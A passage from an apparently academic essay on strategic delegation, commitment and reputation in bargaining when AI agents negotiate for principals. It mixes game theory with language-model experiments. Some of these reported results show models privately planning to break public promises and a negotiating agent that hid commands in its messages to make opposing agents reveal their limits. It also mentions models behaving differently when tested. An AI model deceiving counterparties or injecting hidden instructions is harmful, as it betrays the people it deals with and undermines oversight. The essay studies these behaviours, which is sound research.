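Kalai and colleagues accept that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the problem to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where the sale goes through only if both sign the same one. The two are unlikely to choose the same contract without talking, but a conversation beforehand would probably be enough, even if nothing they said were binding.

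*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) summarises a related objection from Peters and Szentes. The devices in these theorems cooperate only with the exact devices they were designed to meet, so they punish a reasonable newcomer whose wording differs. Programs that rely on proof or simulation help with this because their response depends on the opponent's behaviour, but they do not settle how to divide the gains.

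Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's result holds for every Pareto optimal outcome. Although it looks stronger on this point because it gives a unique equilibrium, something else still has to determine which outcome the principals aim for. They would disagree about which to choose whether they used distorted goals or binding rules.

### Tests with language models

Until recently, few people could write programs that made sense of an unfamiliar opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models have made programs that can interpret an opponent's code much more practical.

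Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name in the code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models as approximate interpreters of a rival's code, and extends the approach to a foraging game.

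Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs against each other under different goals. Some tried only to maximise their own payoff, some had to do so without deception or exploitation, and others were encouraged to deceive. The deceptive agents did not substantially outperform their opponents. The researchers then simulated a population in which the more successful types spread. In a coin-collecting game on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were both stable. A goal other than the principal's own payoff therefore gave no advantage in the coin game, though it could survive in the dilemma. All the agents ran on one model, Kimi K2, which newer systems have since overtaken.

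Glass replaced code with plain English. One player can split a sum of money or keep it all, and a language model makes the choice by applying that player's written strategy to the recipient's. Nine strategies played each other in both roles. The highest scorer shared only with recipients that would share with it. The strategy of always keeping the money came last because only the unconditionally generous strategy shared with it. At the stakes used, persuading one more player to share made up for about five acts of sharing, so it was valuable to have a strategy that others could easily recognise as cooperative. Since the language model carried out every strategy itself, no player could promise one thing and then do another.

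*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of whether binding can replace a change of goals, because it varied the means of commitment while keeping the models' instructions the same. Six models were told to maximise their own points in four games where each player is tempted not to cooperate. With no means of commitment, they achieved only 7 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. They achieved about 70 per cent when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose full plan was public, and about 80 per cent when they could sign contracts that required payments for particular actions. Both figures rose to almost 100 per cent when the researchers simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models.

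These contracts worked like Schelling's bet on the house, since they changed an agent's payoff from each action without changing its goal. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them, so they solved at least part of the coordination problem. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem does not rule out bad equilibria, such as one in which every agent rejects the contract and defects.

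An announcement is a poor substitute for a device of this kind. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models state their intentions publicly before acting. Some models treated the statements as binding and others did not, which led to a gap in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. In the settings with the most deception, the model was already privately planning to break its promise when it made it in more than 90 per cent of the cases where a promise was broken.

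### The strategy-stealing assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) examines a broader form of the equivalence in the debate over whether people could compete with AI systems that have other goals. The premise is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning influence they can decide later how to use. If the premise holds and people start with 99 per cent of the world's resources, they can expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence.

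The name comes from a proof about certain board games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy herself. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

Christiano starts from this premise and lists ways it could fail. The most basic is that people may not know how to build a faithful AI as capable as an unfaithful one, in which case they cannot copy strategies that depend on that capability. People may also care less about the distant future than their competitors do, which Christiano expects would give unaligned systems a one-time advantage without changing the basic dynamics. Finally, people are physically fragile, so an AI might threaten to kill them when they have no comparable threat to make.

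The exception for threats is particularly relevant to commitment. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so a faithful agent can usually pursue them in the same way as an unfaithful one. But carrying out a threat may destroy something the principal values. She can bind her agent to the same threat as a rival that does not care about the damage, but if the threat fails and her agent carries it out, she suffers a loss that the rival would not.

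A faithful agent can also inherit its principal's mistakes. If it takes only actions that she understands and approves, it cannot copy a strategy too complicated for her to follow. The problem is smaller for an agent that can act on what she would want after careful thought, but she is then less able to check what it is doing.

### What the equivalence requires

The one-sided argument requires an enforceable device that the rival can see and understand, such as a program the agent cannot replace, a contract with penalties or a mediator that acts in the agent's place. If the rival can recognise a distorted objective but cannot see that a faithful agent is bound, only the distorted agent will change the rival's behaviour.

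The commitment works only if nobody who would prefer to cancel it has the power to do so. In the two-offer bargain, the principal herself would prefer to cancel it, so she must not be able to. Giving the agent a distorted objective does not solve this problem if she can still replace the agent or overrule it.

The principal must also be able to specify the strategy. "Produce 1/4" is easy to write down, but a distorted agent can work out how to respond to situations its principal never considered. To match it in all of them, a bound agent needs a rule that covers every such situation, or some way of working out what the rule requires.

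Finally, the bound agent must be able to act on the same information as the distorted one. In the quantity contest, suppose the firms learn after making their arrangements that demand is stronger than expected, so that the price is 1.3 minus total output. An agent that believes a unit costs 3/8 raises its output to 0.35, and firm 1 earns about 0.079. With a faithful agent bound to an output of 1/4, the firm earns only about 0.069. If the agent were instead bound to produce half the difference between the price at zero output, here 1.3, and the true unit cost, it would produce 0.4 and the firm would earn 0.08. This rule works only if the agent can observe demand and its commitment lets it adjust output in response.

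The rival may have some of the relevant information. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe two countries on the verge of war, one of which could prove its strength by admitting inspectors. The inspectors would also discover its weak point, so it may refuse and end up fighting a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that reveals the information only if the other side's device is bound not to exploit it. Without this device, the countries' agents could not carry out a peace agreement whose terms depended on the first country's true strength.

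## Using toughness and reputation without a binding commitment

A principal who has no enforceable way to bind her agent can still tell it to bargain hard. It can bluff about what she would accept, open with a high demand, wait for a better offer, or build a record of refusing bad ones. None of these tactics helps in the two-offer bargain as it stands, and neither does announcing that her agent will refuse the poor split, because the rival knows her payoffs, makes a single offer and never meets her again.

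### Bluffs, hard openings and patience

A bluff works only on a rival that is unsure whom it is facing. Suppose some principals have an offer from someone else worth 1.5 to them, so they would refuse the poor split. If the rival thinks it faces such a principal with probability q, the poor split earns it 2 × (1 − q) on average and the good split earns it 1. It therefore offers the good split whenever q is above 1/2. A principal with no other offer then gets 2 because the rival can't tell her agent from the agents of principals who have one. Her agent can't raise q by claiming to have another offer, since every agent would make that claim whether or not it was true.

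A high opening demand is also easy to make, so the rival learns something from it only if sticking to it hurts a principal who is eager to settle. A seller who can keep a house for another year can hold out for a high price, while one who has to move next month can't, so a buyer has some reason to believe a seller who hasn't lowered the price for months.

A faithful agent can gain from its principal's patience without pretending. The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982) analysed a bargain in which two sides take turns proposing how to split a sum that is worth less to them the longer they wait. If each round of delay reduces the sum's value by 20 per cent for both sides, the side that proposes first gets about 56 per cent of it. If the first proposer loses only 10 per cent per round while the other side still loses 20 per cent, the first proposer gets about 71 per cent. The rival gives way because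 the principal really does lose less by waiting, and a faithful agent that knows how much she loses will bargain accordingly. An agent that held out for longer than those losses justified would be bluffing or would have a distorted objective.

### The chain-store paradox

A record of past refusals is harder to fake because each refusal means giving something up. Reinhard Selten (1978) showed that even such a record may not make a threat believable. In his example, a chain store operates in 20 towns, and a different competitor in each town decides in turn whether to enter. If the competitor stays out, it earns 1 and the chain earns 5 in that town. If it enters, each earns 2 if the chain accommodates it and 0 if the chain starts a price war. The competitor's payoffs match the rival's in the two-offer bargain, where offering the poor split corresponds to entering.

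In the twentieth town, the chain has no later entrants to scare off, so it accommodates. The nineteenth competitor knows that nothing the chain does will affect the last town, so a fight in the nineteenth would also be pointless. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain earns 2 in each, or 40 in all. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight early entrants to deter later ones. Selten accepted the logic of accommodating but found deterrence more convincing, and would have fought if playing as the chain.

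In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, resolved the paradox by making competitors slightly unsure whether the chain is an ordinary one. Suppose competitors think there is a probability p that the chain always fights, perhaps because its managers enjoy fighting. An ordinary chain still accommodates in the last town, so the last competitor stays out only if p is above 1/2.

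In the second-to-last town, if p is small, an ordinary chain fights just often enough that a fight raises the last competitor's belief to 1/2. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the total chance of a fight, so that chance must be 2p. Entry becomes unprofitable when the chance of a fight exceeds 1/2, which happens when p is above 1/4. The threshold is 1/8 one town earlier, and it halves again with each town before that.

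With ten towns left, the threshold is 1/1,024. If competitors think there is one chance in a thousand that the chain always fights, they stay out of the first 11 towns without ever seeing a price war. An ordinary chain then expects 5 from each of those towns and an average of 2 from each of the last nine, for a total of 73 instead of 40.

### Imitating a committed agent

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine (1989) proved a more general result for a player who meets a long series of rivals, each caring only about its own encounter. If the rivals think the player might be committed to its Stackelberg action, a sufficiently patient player gets close to its Stackelberg payoff in every Nash equilibrium.

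The proof works by counting how many rivals could fail to give way. Suppose the principal's agent plays the two-offer bargain with one rival after another, and each rival can see what happened before. At the start, the rivals think there is one chance in a thousand that the agent is a committed type, which always refuses the poor split. The agent is free and faithful, but it copies the committed type by refusing every time.

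A rival offers the poor split only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most 1/2. After a refusal, the next rival divides its belief that the agent is the committed type by that chance, so the belief at least doubles. After nine refusals the belief is at least 512/1,000, which is more than 1/2, so no later rival offers the poor split. The agent therefore has to refuse at most nine times, no matter when the poor offers come.

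The principal gets 0 from each refused offer and 2 from every other deal. If she values each deal at a fraction δ of the one before it, her worst case is that all nine refusals come first, which gives her a discounted average of 2δ⁹ per deal. With δ = 0.99, that is about 1.83, compared with 1 if her agent always accepted. Even if rivals' prior suspicion is only one in a million instead of one in a thousand, she needs at most 19 refusals.

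The bound holds because the player can always copy the committed type. *Stochastic Control Approach to Reputation Games* (2016) uses the same step to derive bounds for players with any given degree of patience. *Equilibrium Behaviors in Repeated Games* (2020) explains that without a possible committed type, a patient player in the endless version of the entry game could earn anything between its floor and its Stackelberg payoff. When a committed type is possible, only equilibria near the top of that range remain.

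An agent that is faithful in each individual act can follow this strategy. When it refuses a poor split early on, it gives up 1 now in exchange for better offers later, and a patient principal would want it to refuse at that moment. So the agent needs neither a distorted objective nor a commitment device.

But the rivals must think that some agents are committed. If they were certain that every agent was free and faithful, their initial belief that an agent was committed would be zero, and doubling it would leave it at zero. A free, faithful agent with a good reputation therefore benefits from the rivals' suspicion that it might be committed. Agents with distorted objectives help to sustain that suspicion, but faithful agents under binding orders would too.

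### When a record does not help

The argument fails if there are too few deals ahead. With four towns left, Selten's chain would need competitors to put the chance of a committed type above 1/16. Impatience has a similar effect. With δ = 0.9, the guaranteed average in the repeated bargain is only 0.77, which is less than the principal would get by accepting every poor split. The guarantee beats acceptance only when δ is above about 0.926. A long-lived rival may be harder to deter than a series of short-lived ones, because it can keep making poor offers to build a reputation of its own.

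Rivals also have to learn what the agent did. *Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (2020) studies rivals who learn about a player's past partly from how earlier rivals treated it. Information from those earlier rivals' choices can build up so slowly that even a very patient player ends up with its lowest equilibrium payoff from the one-off game. An agent that negotiates in private and leaves no public record may have a similar problem.

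Toughness at least has the advantage that a rival who doubts it will test it, by offering the agent the poor split and then seeing it refuse. In a trust game, someone who doubts the other player declines to deal and so learns nothing. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) notes that the standard theorems guarantee a patient player only its minimum payoff in such a game.

Copies of a language model create another problem. If a rival can buy access to the same model, the rival can offer it the poor split a thousand times before the first real negotiation. If the model always accepts, the rival will have little reason to suspect that it is a committed type. Private instructions restore some doubt, because the rival doesn't know whether this user has told her copy to hold out. The copies may also share a reputation, so one that gives way for a hurried user makes the others look softer. Each principal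 would then prefer that somebody else's agent bear the losses from the early refusals.

### Negotiation experiments with language models

Experiments with language-model negotiators have mostly tested single encounters between agents that don't know each other's limits. Reputation can't help in such encounters, though bluffing and secrecy might. Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations over the price of a chair, a tenancy and a job offer. The agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now far behind the best. The researchers used another model to score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance.

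Agents with dominant instructions earned more points when they reached a deal, though they and their counterparts created less value together. Warm agents earned fewer points from each deal in the tenancy and job negotiations but reached deals often enough to earn more points overall. Dominance had no significant effect on how often agents reached a deal. These results are correlations, because people chose what instructions to write, so something else about a warm or dominant prompt may explain part of them. They are still hard to reconcile with the idea that a principal loses by sending a cooperative agent into a competitive setting.

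The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them towards the limits they had disclosed. It used no threats or commitments. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4 per cent, and because the competition also counted those ratings, it did not win overall. The best all-round agent prepared carefully before negotiating, protected its plans from the other side and reached agreement 81 per cent of the time. It ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. Since agents met each other only once, the competition could not show whether the impression an agent makes affects its later deals.

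Many models are bad at keeping a principal's limits secret. *Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,298 synthetic cases in bargaining, complaints, financial advice and other settings. In the cases about secrecy, an opposing model that had not seen the principal's private information tried to reconstruct it from the agent's reply. The leakage score is the share it recovered, weighted by how damaging each fact was. In one rental negotiation, GPT-5.5 revealed its user's budget and lease constraints.

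The researchers then trained three smaller models by rewarding them for advancing the task and penalising them for what the opponent recovered. Training reduced leakage far more reliably than prompting the models to reason about loyalty:

| Model | Leakage, ordinary prompt | Leakage, loyalty prompt | Leakage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 12.5% | not trained |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 16.3% | not trained |
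| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 19.3% | 5.6% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 56.5% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 54.2% | 19.0% |

The trained models also made more progress on their users' tasks, so they had not simply stopped talking. Huang and colleagues checked 500 replies from each model before and after training and found false or misleading statements in at most 3.1 per cent, with similar rates both times, so the models had not started lying to protect their secrets either. The study measured control over information and did not test whether a loyal agent would turn down a poor offer. But control over information still matters for bargaining, because bluffs and hard openings are useless once an agent has revealed its principal's limits to a rival.

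### What an agent may tell the other side

Some bluffs are lies, and developers restrict lying. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026) made honesty and transparency one of five core values in the company's public description of how its models should behave. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model should be truthful about what it knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about.

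In the previous version, OpenAI (2025) said that a model should treat a user's private content as confidential by default. Before sharing it with an outside party, the model should consider whether that party is trustworthy and whether the user's request covers the disclosure. When asked about confidential instructions, it should decline to answer rather than lie. OpenAI allowed a lie only as a last resort, for instance when nothing else would protect information that higher-level instructions had explicitly marked as confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in practice.

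Under Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. It should almost never lie or actively deceive anyone, including by using technically true statements to create a false impression.

Under rules like these, an agent can keep its principal's lowest acceptable price private and ask for more than that, since making a demand isn't claiming that she would refuse less. It can't invent another buyer or announce that it will refuse the poor split if it intends to accept. Cases in between are less clear, and Huang and colleagues describe the boundary between strategic ambiguity and deception as an open question.

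How much an agent loses by being honest depends on what rivals already believe. It loses nothing against the well-informed rival in the two-offer bargain, because the bluff would have failed anyway. Suppose instead that 40 per cent of principals have another offer worth 1.5. If rivals can't trust what agents tell them, they offer everyone the poor split, worth 1, and the 40 per cent take their other offer instead. If rivals know that agents don't lie, an agent whose principal has another offer can mention it and get the good split, worth 2, while the remaining principals still get 1.

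The effect can reverse if 60 per cent of agents have another offer. A rival that can't tell which agents these are offers everyone the good split. But if the rival asks, and the agents with real offers answer truthfully, an honest agent that declines to answer reveals that it has no other offer. Its principal then gets 1, whereas a successful lie would have brought her 2.

Over many deals, honesty can also make a threat believable. In the model of *A Reputation for Honesty* (2020), a patient player announces what it will do before each encounter, and later rivals get some evidence of whether it kept its word. If the rivals are slightly unsure which actions are available to the player each time, it can secure close to its expected Stackelberg payoff in every equilibrium by building a record of keeping its word. Without that uncertainty, some equilibria leave it with a low payoff. An agent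 with this reputation can change its demands from one deal to the next, as long as it refuses the poor split whenever it has announced that it will.

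## Checking what rivals can see and verify

In the two-offer bargain, the rival knows what kind of agent it faces. If it didn't, it would have to base its offer on a guess about how the agent would reply, and the principal's private arrangements with her agent couldn't affect that guess. This problem applies equally to a distorted objective and a binding order.

### Contracts that rivals cannot see

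Katz (1991) asked in *Game-Playing Agents* whether a contract between a principal and her agent can serve as a commitment if the other side can't read it. In Nash equilibrium it can't, provided everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems of employing an agent, such as getting it to work hard. The agents then reach the same outcomes as principals who play for themselves.

The quantity contest shows why. Firm 1 earned 1/32 when it visibly bound its agent to produce 1/4, because firm 2 cut its output to 1/8. Suppose firm 1 gives the same order in secret, and firm 2 expects it and produces 1/8. Firm 1 would then do better to order 3/16, which earns about 0.035 instead of 0.031, and firm 2 wouldn't notice the difference. Firm 2 can work this out, so it has no reason to expect 1/4. The only output that firm 1 would not want to change when firm 2 expects it is 1/6, which is what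 a free faithful agent produces. A secretly misreported cost fails for the same reason.

The two-offer bargain is less clear-cut because it has two Nash equilibria, and Katz's result rules out neither. If the rival expects a free faithful agent, it offers the poor split, and a principal who has secretly sent a tough agent gets 0 instead of the 1 she would have got from an agent that accepts. If the rival expects a tough agent, it offers the good split, and the principal gets 2 whichever agent she has sent, so she has no reason to send a soft one. A threat to refuse lowers her payoff only if the rival offers the poor split, whereas firm 1 has to overproduce every time it wants firm 2 to give way. A hidden contract therefore can't create the rival's belief that the agent is tough, but it can make that belief correct if the rival already holds it.

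Katz also describes an exception, in which a principal may have to write certain terms into a contract for reasons unrelated to the rival. For example, if she can't observe how hard a salesman works, she may have to pay him by the sale. A rival that knows this can infer, without seeing his contract, that the salesman will be aggressive. Katz expects that such problems will usually be present.

### Hiring an agent as a signal

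In *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, Koçkesen and Ok (2002) point out another limit to Katz's result. In games played in stages, a hidden contract adds no new Nash equilibria, but it might make an existing equilibrium credible even though it is not subgame-perfect.

Their example is nearly the same as the two-offer bargain. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer gives the proposer $1 and the responder $5, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. The responder can pay to hire a delegate under one of two contracts. The tough contract pays the delegate only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, and the weak contract pays only for accepting. The proposer can see whether the responder has hired a delegate, but not under which contract.

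The proposer makes the high offer if it thinks the contract is tough with probability at least 4/5, since a low offer would then earn it at most 5 × 1/5 = 1. In one kind of equilibrium, the responder hires a delegate, usually a tough one, and receives the high offer. In the other kind, the responder plays in person and gets $1, because the proposer would treat any delegate as too likely to be weak.

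Koçkesen and Ok find the second kind implausible. A responder who hired a weak delegate would be paying to get the $1 she could have had without one, so a proposer who meets a delegate should conclude that the contract is tough. Game theorists call this inference forward induction. Using a related restriction on beliefs, Koçkesen and Ok prove that a principal will always delegate if hiring is cheap enough and the original game has a suitable Nash equilibrium that she prefers to the subgame-perfect outcome. In their model, only one side can delegate and nobody can renegotiate the contract. *Unobservable contracts as precommitments* (2007) extends the analysis to games in which both sides can sign hidden contracts. In these games, any Nash equilibrium outcome that gives both players more than their floors can occur, including the good split in the two-offer bargain.

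People do not always draw this inference. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game, a take-it-or-leave-it bargain over how to split a sum. When responders used delegates under contracts that proposers couldn't see, the responders' share fell. Proposers expected the delegates to be more willing to accept a low offer, the opposite of what forward induction implies. Proposers who used delegates got a larger share, even though they weren't using them as a commitment. Responders may have been reluctant to refuse because a refusal would also have cost the delegate money.

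The inference is weaker still for AI agents. It depends on delegation being costly and having no other likely purpose, but people hand negotiations to software because it is cheap and saves time. A rival therefore learns very little about an AI agent's instructions from meeting it. The rival would learn more from seeing the principal pay for something useful only as a commitment.

### Seeing an agent's goals some of the time

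In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied which preferences last in a population whose members meet in random pairs. Each member acts on its own preferences, but its true payoffs determine how fast its type spreads. When everyone can see everyone else's preferences, any stable outcome is efficient, which here means roughly that the players could not all do better by behaving differently. When nobody can see them, any stable outcome is a Nash equilibrium under the true payoffs, and every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by switching, is stable.

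This agrees with Katz about completely hidden goals. The result for visible goals seems to conflict with the quantity contest, where two firms that misreported their costs both ended up worse off. But those firms could only choose what cost to report, whereas Dekel and colleagues place no such limit on preferences, so a player might prefer to cooperate only with its own kind.

Their conclusions about outcomes without randomisation mostly hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. The exception is that even a little visibility can destabilise an inefficient strict equilibrium. Suppose two players get 2 each if both choose B, 1 each if both choose A, and nothing if their choices differ. A population that always chooses A is stable when preferences are hidden. But if both members of a pair can see each other's preferences one time in a hundred, a few newcomers who choose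 B when they recognise each other, and A otherwise, will earn slightly more than everyone else and spread.

A variant of the quantity contest gives an idea of how the gain from commitment depends on visibility. Suppose firm 1 binds its agent to an output q. With probability r, firm 2 sees q exactly and produces its best response, (1/2 − q)/2. Otherwise it sees nothing and produces b, its best response to the output it expects. Firm 1 therefore chooses q to maximise

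q × (1/2 − q − r(1/2 − q)/2 − (1 − r)b).

In equilibrium firm 2's expectation is correct, so b is also (1/2 − q)/2, and firm 1's output works out at 1/(6 − 2r).

| Chance that firm 2 sees the commitment | Firm 1's output | Firm 1's profit | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.0278 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.172 | 0.0282 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.200 | 0.0300 | 64% |
| 90% | 0.238 | 0.0312 | 98% |
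| 100% | 0.250 | 0.0313 | 100% |

The gain shrinks gradually here, so a principal who is usually visible loses very little. Distorted objectives can also survive when rivals see them imperfectly. Heifetz and colleagues proved their main theorem for preferences that rivals see perfectly, but in an example where rivals see them with noise, the population still did not settle on maximising true payoffs. They could not prove this in general because games with hidden preferences often have many equilibria close together.

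### Noise and the cost of looking

A rival that always observes a commitment with slight error poses a different problem from one that sometimes observes it perfectly. Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise in what the second mover observes eliminates the advantage of moving first.

For example, suppose that binding the agent in the two-offer bargain lowers the principal's payoff by 0.1, and that the rival gets a reading of whether the agent is bound, which is right 99 per cent of the time. If the rival is certain that the principal always binds her agent, it will treat a reading of "free" as an error and offer the good split anyway. But then the principal can gain 0.1 by leaving her agent free, so always binding is not an equilibrium. Whether the reading is right 99 or 99.9 per cent of the time, the only equilibrium in which neither side randomises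 is one where she never binds her agent, the rival always offers the poor split, and her payoff is 1.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomisation. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The bargain with a fee also has such an equilibrium, in which the principal binds her agent 99 per cent of the time. The rival always offers the good split when its reading is "bound", and does so about 90 per cent of the time when its reading is "free", because the agent is then equally likely to be bound or free. The principal averages about 1.898, compared with 1.9 if the rival could see perfectly.

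The bad equilibrium still exists, so the reply shows only that the advantage can survive noise. Van Damme and Hurkens also gave a theory of equilibrium selection that picks the good equilibrium in Bagwell's game. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) proved a more general result in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*. Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, at least one subgame-perfect outcome of the game without noise is close to an equilibrium outcome of the game with a little noise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a game like Bagwell's, each with a different signal quality, which found no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

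In theory, a small cost of looking can be as harmful as noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second mover has to pay even a little to observe the first, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if it could observe nothing. A rival that is sure what it will find won't pay to look, and a principal whose rival never looks has no reason to bind her agent. Commitment regains its value when the players are less than fully rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, also found a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment in contests where the second mover can choose how precise a signal to buy.

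These arguments about tiny imperfections depend heavily on perfectly rational players who are certain of each other's plans, so they seem a poor reason to give up on commitment. They better support making the evidence free and quick to check. If a principal can show her rival either one page of contract terms or a thousand pages of training logs, she should choose the page, even if the logs contain more information.

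### Visible contracts and stubborn rivals

A rival may see a contract and still not give way. Huck, Müller and Normann (2004), in *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, had 72 students in Berlin play the owners and managers of competing firms. The price was 60 minus total output, and production cost nothing. Each owner chose between a contract that rewarded profit alone and one that added a bonus for sales. Everyone in the market saw the contracts before the managers chose their outputs.

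In theory, two managers rewarded for profit alone produce 20 each, and their owners earn 400 each. If one owner switches to the sales bonus, that owner's manager should produce 28, the other manager should cut output to 16, and the switching owner should earn 448. Both owners should therefore choose the bonus, and each would then earn only 288.

The owners mostly did not choose the bonus. Huck and colleagues ran three versions of the experiment, with 180 contract choices in each. Owners chose the bonus in 17.8 per cent of cases when the same firms met throughout, 16.1 per cent when firms changed opponents every year, and 26.7 per cent when the managers also had only one decision a year. In the second version, every owner chose the profit contract in each of the last five years.

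The managers' behaviour explains much of this. When the same firms met throughout and only one manager had a bonus, that manager produced 24.3 on average instead of 28, and the other 23.0 instead of 16. The owner who chose the bonus earned about 293. Given how managers actually responded, the profit contract was the better choice whatever the other owner did. Huck and colleagues suggest that the disadvantaged managers disliked earning less than their opponents and were willing to lose money to prevent it.

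*Delegation with strategic complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports results closer to the theory. In the experiment, which had 180 participants, each principal publicly chose a weight between 0 and 2 for her own payoff in her agent's reward, and the weight on the other principal's payoff brought the total to 1. A weight of 1 made the agent faithful, and a weight above 1 made it want the other principal to do badly. In a game where each side should do less when the other does more, as in the quantity contest, theory predicts a weight of 1.4. Principals chose 1.382 on average, and in 73.6 per cent of cases they distorted their agent's reward in the competitive direction.

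In a second game, where each side gains by doing more when the other does more, principals should have chosen 0.6, which would have made their agents cooperative. They chose 1.186 on average. The agents already behaved more cooperatively than their rewards warranted, so the principals had little to gain by making them more cooperative. When the other side's agents do not respond as the model assumes, the predicted gain from distortion can therefore disappear, or the opposite distortion can become the better choice.

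Potters and Yang also describe field evidence from Bloomfield (2018) that visibility matters. In industries where firms compete on quantity, executives' pay depended more on revenue in more concentrated markets, but only after companies were required to disclose executive pay. The pattern did not appear in industries where firms compete on price. These results are what one would expect if companies chose these contracts partly for rivals to see, though other changes in those industries might have contributed.

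Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, found that bargaining was substantially less efficient when agents did it instead of their principals. A principal who gets a better share of each deal through a visible contract might still end up worse off if fewer deals go through.

### What a principal can prove about an AI agent

A rival facing an AI agent can often see only some of the arrangements. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, studies this case for security games, where an attacker can observe some aspects of a defender's actions before choosing a target. A principal can expect a rival to respond to the part it can check and to assume she chose the rest to suit herself.

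Money held by a third party is one of the easier things to check. Suppose the principal deposits 1.5 with an escrow company, which will give it to charity if she accepts the poor split. Like Schelling's bet on the house, the deposit makes a faithful agent refuse, because accepting would leave her with −0.5. The rival must confirm that the deposit exists, that the company will find out about any deal, and that nobody has secretly agreed to refund the money. It doesn't have to examine the agent's workings, but it must believe that the agent cares about its principal's losses, so a reputation for faithfulness makes the threat more believable.

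Published code can be stronger evidence. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* extends research on programs that read each other's code to players with private information. This research assumes that each program can respond to the other's actual code, but in practice a principal could publish one program and run another. To rule this out, the rival needs either a host that both sides trust to run the published version or hardware that signs a statement of what it is running. A simple bidding program's objective may be a single line of code, so publishing the code can prove a distorted objective as easily as it proves a rule.

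A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and a rival can't read them to find out how the model values a poor split. But the principal can put a short program between the model and the rival to block any acceptance of the poor split. The rival can check this program without understanding the model, as long as deals use a standard form that the program can recognise and the principal can't accept in any other way. There is no comparably short check for a goal inside the model.

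A system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, is easy to read but hard to authenticate. The rival needs the company that hosts the model to confirm that the prompt is in use, and even then the model may not follow it. Both problems arise whether the prompt orders the model to refuse the poor split or tells it to value that split at −1.

Training records show what a developer rewarded, which may differ from the goals the model learned. The rival would also have to verify that the records belong to this model and that nobody has trained it further since. Public records of general training may be more useful than private ones about bargaining, for the reason Katz gives. If a developer is known to train its models not to lie, for reasons unrelated to this rival, the rival has some grounds to believe an agent that says it will refuse.

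The rival can also test the agent. It should offer the good split if it thinks the agent is more likely than not to refuse the poor one, so a fairly short run of refusals would be enough if the agent behaved the same way in tests as in real negotiations. That is doubtful for recent language models, which sometimes notice that they are being tested and may then behave differently. If the rival thinks an agent that always refuses in tests has only an even chance of refusing in a real negotiation, the rival expects to do equally well by offering either split.

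Tests also can't distinguish an agent that dislikes the poor split from one under orders to refuse it. Although the rival only needs to predict one reply in the two-offer bargain, the difference matters if the principal chose a distorted objective to keep her agent tough in situations nobody had listed. The rival then has to judge how the agent will behave in untested situations.

A narrow commitment is usually easier to prove to a suspicious rival than a distorted goal, because the rival can check a deposit or a short filter directly but has to infer a language model's goals. This advantage disappears for simple programs with a published objective. It also disappears for learning agents such as Kolumbus and Nisan's, whose rivals need no proof because they adapt to what they encounter over many rounds. The advantage shrinks as the commitment becomes broader. A short program can block one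 specified offer, but an order to refuse any unfair proposal leaves the model to decide what is unfair. The rival must then predict the model's judgement, much as it would have to predict that of an agent with distorted goals.

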